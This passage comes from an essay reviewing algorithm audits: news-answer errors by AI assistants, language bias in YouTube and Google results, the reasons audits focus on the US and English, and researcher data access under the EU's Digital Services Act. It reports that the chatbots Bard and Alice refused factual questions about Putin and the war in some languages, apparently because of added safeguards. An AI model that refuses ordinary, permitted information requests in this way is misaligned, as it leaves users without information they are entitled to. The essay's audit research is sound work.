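Significant problems were common everywhere in the study, since even the lowest rate was 26%. But the EBU (2025) went too far when it said in a press release that the study confirmed that the problem "is not tied to language, market or AI assistant". Gemini's answers had significant problems 76% of the time, about twice as often as those of any other assistant, and according to the full report, the researchers did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

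Chance is unlikely to explain the range. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers, so if the true rate were 45% everywhere, about 95% of broadcasters would have reported between 36% and 54%. But each broadcaster's own journalists rated the answers, and some may have been stricter than others. The question also differed slightly, because each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. An assistant could do badly only because it had trouble reading that broadcaster's website.

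The assistants were significantly less likely to omit any source links when they answered in English, a result that depends less on the journalists' judgement. Georgia's public broadcaster also complained that most answers relied on English-language summaries even when it had asked them to use its own site. Relying on English sources may help a chatbot get international news right, but it works poorly for news about Georgia.

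The study also covers fewer regions than its number of languages suggests. Apart from those in the United States and Canada, all the participating broadcasters were in Europe or Georgia. None were from Africa, Latin America, or South or East Asia, so the study can't show how the assistants handle Hindi or Swahili.

### Algorithm, content or moderation

A platform may give worse results in one language for at least three reasons. Good material may be scarcer in that language, the platform may do less to remove harmful material in it, or the algorithm may favour another language. An outside auditor normally sees only the combined effect.

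To show that YouTube favours Russian, for instance, an auditor would need to know how much suitable content exists in each language. If 95% of the children's videos likely to interest a viewer in Kyrgyzstan were in Russian, but only 70% of YouTube's recommendations were, the algorithm would be favouring Kyrgyz, although parents would still see mostly Russian videos.

Escher and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the supply of videos explains their results. First, just two channels offer more than 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz children's videos, enough for an hour a day for almost four years. Second, they argue that if YouTube's recommendations only reflected supply, they would mostly be English videos, because English is the most common language on the platform.

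Neither argument settles the matter. The 1,300 hours show that YouTube could fill a child's feed with Kyrgyz videos, but not that it ranks them below equally popular Russian ones. The second argument is based on the supply of videos across all of YouTube, but those that match a search typed in Cyrillic are probably in Russian much more often than YouTube videos overall. Escher and colleagues accept that the number or popularity of videos in each language may be the mechanism.

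In another of their tests, a simulated child used a device on which an adult had already watched Kyrgyz videos. YouTube recommended more Kyrgyz videos at every step than it did to children with their own devices, even if the child had watched Russian ones. Only the viewing history had changed, so YouTube could have recommended more Kyrgyz videos to the children with their own devices. However, many of the videos it recommended on shared devices were Kyrgyz films, so a shortage of popular videos made specifically for children could still be part of the explanation.

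Dabran-Zivan and colleagues, by contrast, assume that a shortage of good scientific information, rather than a bias in Google's algorithm, caused the differences between languages. This is plausible because scientific journals publish so much in English, but the researchers did not test it. They could have looked for good Russian pages that Google had ranked below the first ten results.

Bard refused to provide information in Russian about Putin, but Google Search returned relevant information, so Urman and Makhortykh could rule out a lack of content in that case. A safeguard that Google had added to the chatbot is a much more likely explanation. The same reasoning applies to Alice's refusals in English, because there is plenty of English material about the war.

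Comparing two written forms of one language can also narrow down the causes. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of censorship in the Chinese answers of every model tested, and more opinionated answers to prompts in Traditional than in Simplified characters. A general weakness in Chinese would not easily explain that difference. Mainland China uses Simplified characters and Taiwan uses Traditional ones, so the models may have learned from texts that were censored to different degrees. But the comparison can't rule out that developers added different safeguards.

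Weak moderation is particularly hard to identify from outside, because an auditor who finds few harmful videos can't tell whether the platform removed them or nobody uploaded them. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) reports interviews with specialists who build moderation systems for four low-resource languages. Some said their tools for collecting posts often mistake their language for English when people write it in Latin letters or mix it with English. A filter trained only on the posts these tools identify correctly would have trouble with these common ways of writing online. The interviews explain how moderation could fail in these languages, but they don't measure how often it does.

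Researchers can properly separate the causes of bias when they control the system's parts. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, did this for software that rates Bengali text as positive or negative. They trained two language models on each of 19 datasets, producing 38 versions, and checked whether each version's ratings changed with the gender, religion or nationality implied in the text.

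Of the 38 versions, 61% gave significantly higher scores to male identities and 24% to female ones. With the same datasets, versions built on a model made for Bengali were generally less biased than those built on a multilingual model. None of the datasets was free of bias, and Das and colleagues concluded that the biases often came from the combination of model and data. Outside auditors cannot run this test on YouTube or Google Search, because only the company can change the ranking algorithm while keeping the available content the same.

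## Why the gap exists and how it might be closed

Outside auditors can run searches and collect recommendations from almost anywhere. Urman and colleagues therefore reject the idea that audits focus on the United States and English because researchers have better access to platforms in some places than in others. Access isn't equal everywhere, since China blocks Google and YouTube. But a researcher in Zurich can search Google in Hindi as easily as in German, so something else must explain why so few researchers do.

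### Equal access, unequal risk

Researchers who can access a platform may still face legal risks when they audit it. Many platforms' terms of service forbid automated data collection, and these terms can change quickly. TikTok allowed non-commercial scraping in 2021 but had banned all automated collection by the end of 2022. In March 2020, after a four-year case brought by Christian Sandvig, a US court ruled that researchers do not commit a crime by creating fictitious accounts on job sites. Companies can still threaten to sue, however, and few researchers could afford to fight them. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, cite AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that stopped investigating Instagram's algorithms under corporate pressure.

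A tenured professor at a rich university can take this risk more easily than a doctoral student whose contract or visa is about to expire. Well-connected researchers can also do work that outsiders can't. In one experiment with Meta, researchers switched some Facebook users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. All 19 researchers worked at US institutions, and two US-based academics had chosen the team.

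This inequality in risk is compatible with the argument in *WEIRD Audits?*, because it affects who becomes an auditor and the review's argument is about what an auditor can test. A professor in Boston breaks the same terms of service whether she scrapes YouTube in English or in Hindi. Unequal risk can therefore explain which countries are studied only if auditors tend to study the places where they work.

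To a large extent, researchers audit the countries where they work. In the preprint's tables, 83% of the studies with a US-based author covered the US, compared with 26% of the rest (although the country was unclear in a third of the rest). English featured in 88% of the studies with a US-based author and 57% of the others. If studies by researchers outside the US replaced half of those with a US-based author, and these rates stayed the same, the US share of all audits would drop from 57% to about 41%, but the English share would drop only from 74% to about 65%.

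Where authors are based therefore explains only part of the gap, as the preprint also concludes. According to the preprint, nine studies covered the UK, although only three had an author there. The calculation is also limited because most of the researchers outside the US were in Europe, and auditors in Lagos or Jakarta might well choose other languages.

### American worries and the choice of platform

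Auditors also follow public debate. Bandy described YouTube as understudied in 2021, but it soon became the second most audited platform after Google Search. In the preprint, Urman et al. attribute this mainly to concern among journalists and non-profits that YouTube's recommendations were radicalizing Americans, especially towards the far right.

The timing is consistent with this explanation, since 20 of the preprint's 22 YouTube audits appeared in 2020 or later. Thirteen of the 22 were about harmful content, but that category also includes false health information. The pandemic could therefore account for some of the increase, and nobody has asked the auditors why they chose YouTube.

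Researchers who started from other countries' politics would have had different reasons to study YouTube. In some authoritarian states, it has served as an alternative to state television and as a place where governments and their opponents compete for attention. The preprint slightly overstates the gap when it says that no audit had studied YouTube outside democracies. Its tables include an audit of religiously intolerant Arabic videos, with one author in Saudi Arabia and the country listed as "Mixed". The general pattern still holds, and the preference for platforms that matter in Western politics may also explain why the preprint found little or no research on Weibo in China or VK in Russia.

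### Missing money and public-sector algorithms

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a shortage of funding for a related gap, the scarcity of independent audits and assessments of AI systems used in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published in ten years, and only about ten to fifteen by their strictest definition. They found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Meanwhile, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

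Most of these systems are very different from the ones in the review. Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organization, audited one that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of harm. Outsiders can't query a ministry's model through a browser, so unequal access is a plausible explanation here. Zaccour and colleagues note that most methods for collecting audit data, such as scraping and sock puppets, work only on systems with a public interface. Their simulated audits of two prediction models also showed that getting some data is not always enough, because estimates of bias can be unreliable when an organization has trimmed or anonymized the data.

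The two counts also can't be used to calculate an audit rate. The audits come from several continents and include three Indian studies of commercial face and speech recognition software, while the 234 algorithms come from one region. Nobody knows how many of those algorithms are still in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't count audits of public-sector systems in rich countries. They base their comparison with the Global North largely on the size of its auditing industry, citing, for example, the 524 British firms that supply AI assurance goods and services.

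Galdon Clavell and Magaard base their case for blaming funding mainly on their own work. Each of their evaluations took place because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for it. Thirteen were short assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, which small teams completed on modest budgets. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that skills would follow if funders paid for and required evaluations. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the 350 to 600 million dollars a year for AI in development, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition.

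Their examples suggest that money isn't the only obstacle, though. Amnesty International, which is well resourced, tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but was refused access. The audit of the child-risk model had funding and broad access to data. It found that the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families, but the institutions that commissioned the report never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore want funders to guarantee publication by contract before an audit begins.

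They could also benefit from the remedy, because auditors would have more work if funders made evaluation compulsory. Eticas sells audits through its commercial arm, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. They disclose these roles, which don't make their count wrong, but someone without a stake in the industry should check the claim that funding matters more than skills or access.

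It is unclear whether funding also explains the gap in platform audits, because Urman and colleagues did not record how the studies were paid for. Scraping a search engine is cheap compared with auditing a hospital system. But costs rise when automated tools do not work in a language, as in the Kyrgyz audit, where students had to label the videos by hand.

### The case for wider coverage

"WEIRD Audits?" argues that problems nobody looks for remain undiscovered and therefore unfixed. For example, Sebastian Scherr and colleagues found that Google showed suicide-prevention helpline information much less often in some languages and countries than in others, and in some countries apparently not at all. An audit limited to a country where Google showed it often would have missed this disparity.

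The argument also assumes that companies fix what audits expose. "WEIRD Audits?" cites a 2019 study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which found that companies had improved their facial-analysis software after an audit publicly named them. The study is good evidence that audits can work, but it concerns commercial software, not search engines or video sites. The preprint limits the evidence to democracies and suggests, without giving an example, that public pressure could have a similar effect elsewhere. A company may also feel less pressure from a small market. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that a country with few of a provider's customers may find nobody who will answer its demands. The benefits of an audit are therefore least certain in many of the places that auditors have neglected.

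Second, Urman and colleagues fear that because policymakers rely on academic research, evidence from Western democracies will lead to rules that suit other countries badly or even harm them. They don't name a law that has done this. Still, a regulator in Indonesia who wants to know how YouTube treats Indonesian users would find very little useful evidence in the review.

### Recommendations and the causes they address

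Urman and colleagues recommend auditing a wider range of platforms and harms, forming partnerships between regions, using finer group categories, and having more non-Western researchers in positions of influence. In both versions of the review, they also ask authors to support their generalizations with evidence. In the preprint, they also ask reviewers, conference organizers and funders to encourage work on neglected places.

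| Recommendation | Cause it addresses | Evidence that it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Study more platforms, harms and regions | Auditors' choice of topics | None given |
| Form partnerships between regions | Concentration of authors; missing local knowledge | Individual projects |
| Use finer, locally relevant group categories | Reliance on Western categories | Would reveal more differences; effect on coverage unknown |
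| Put more non-Western researchers on committees and editorial boards | Western control over publication | None given for audits |
| Require evidence for generalizations | None; limits the damage from narrow coverage | None given |
| Have funders encourage work on neglected places | Lack of money | None given for platform audits |

The first recommendation largely restates the goal. Researchers already know that they could study Instagram or Hindi, and urging them to do so doesn't change what they can publish or get funded.

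Partnerships have the most practical support. The question for the Kyrgyz audit came from local parents, and the same team couldn't interpret its results in Algeria because it lacked similar local knowledge. This is only one project, but it shows that local partners can help choose questions and interpret results as well as translate.

The proposal for committees and editorial boards comes from psychology, where Jeffrey Arnett had linked the field's American focus to the dominance of US institutions among journal editors. The evidence for a similar link in algorithm auditing is thin. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannák looked through conference websites and thought that US institutions were especially prominent at FAccT, but they said this was not a systematic analysis. Even a systematic count would not show that reviewers reject audits of other countries, because that would require comparing submissions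 with acceptances.

Journals could start asking for evidence behind generalizations at once and with little effort, though this would not produce any new audits. Under this rule, each of the 18 English-only studies in the preprint without a clear country would need either a statement of where its findings apply or evidence that they hold more widely.

A requirement with consequences may work better than encouragement. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that clinical trial registrations tripled within two years after medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005. Requirements can also fail, however. New York City requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published an audit.

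### Researcher access under the EU's Digital Services Act

The review's recommendations do not cover legal risk or access to data, although access has become harder. According to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) partly fills this gap by requiring platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission's *FAQs* (2025) explain the two routes to data under Article 40. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. For non-public data, they must belong to a research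 institution and apply to a national regulator, under a procedure set out in July 2025 in a delegated act, a supplementary EU regulation. Applications opened on 29 October 2025.

Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content, discrimination or threats to elections. Researchers can be based anywhere, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*. A university in Nairobi could therefore request TikTok data to study an election in Germany, but neither it nor a university in Berlin could use the law to study an election in Kenya.

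If the system works, it should help with neglected European languages. The review counts only one audit each for Greek and Swedish, and lists none for Polish or Romanian. Research on how platforms treat Arabic speakers in the EU would probably qualify too, and might reveal weaknesses that also affect Arabic speakers elsewhere. The law offers much less for Hindi or Indonesian. It could widen the gap between Europe and other regions by making questions about Europe easier to answer. It doesn't help with Yandex or Baidu either, because Google and Bing are the only conventional search engines on the list.

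The applicant's location still matters in practice. Researchers must analyse the risks to privacy and data security and describe how they will control them. *Data Access for Researchers*, by CELE, an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression, warns that many institutions in the Global South lack the means to meet these requirements. These institutions might have to depend on richer partners, who could then influence what the institutions study. The partnerships that Urman and colleagues recommend carry the same risk unless local researchers help choose the questions.

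The route to non-public data can't have changed what auditors study so far. Regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Researchers who want to compare platforms must also file a separate application for each one. Public data has been difficult to get too. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to provide adequate access to public data.

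Other countries could write similar rules that address their own risks. CELE mentions a Brazilian bill with a data-access clause, which could give researchers legal access to data for studying questions about Brazil that the EU's law doesn't cover.
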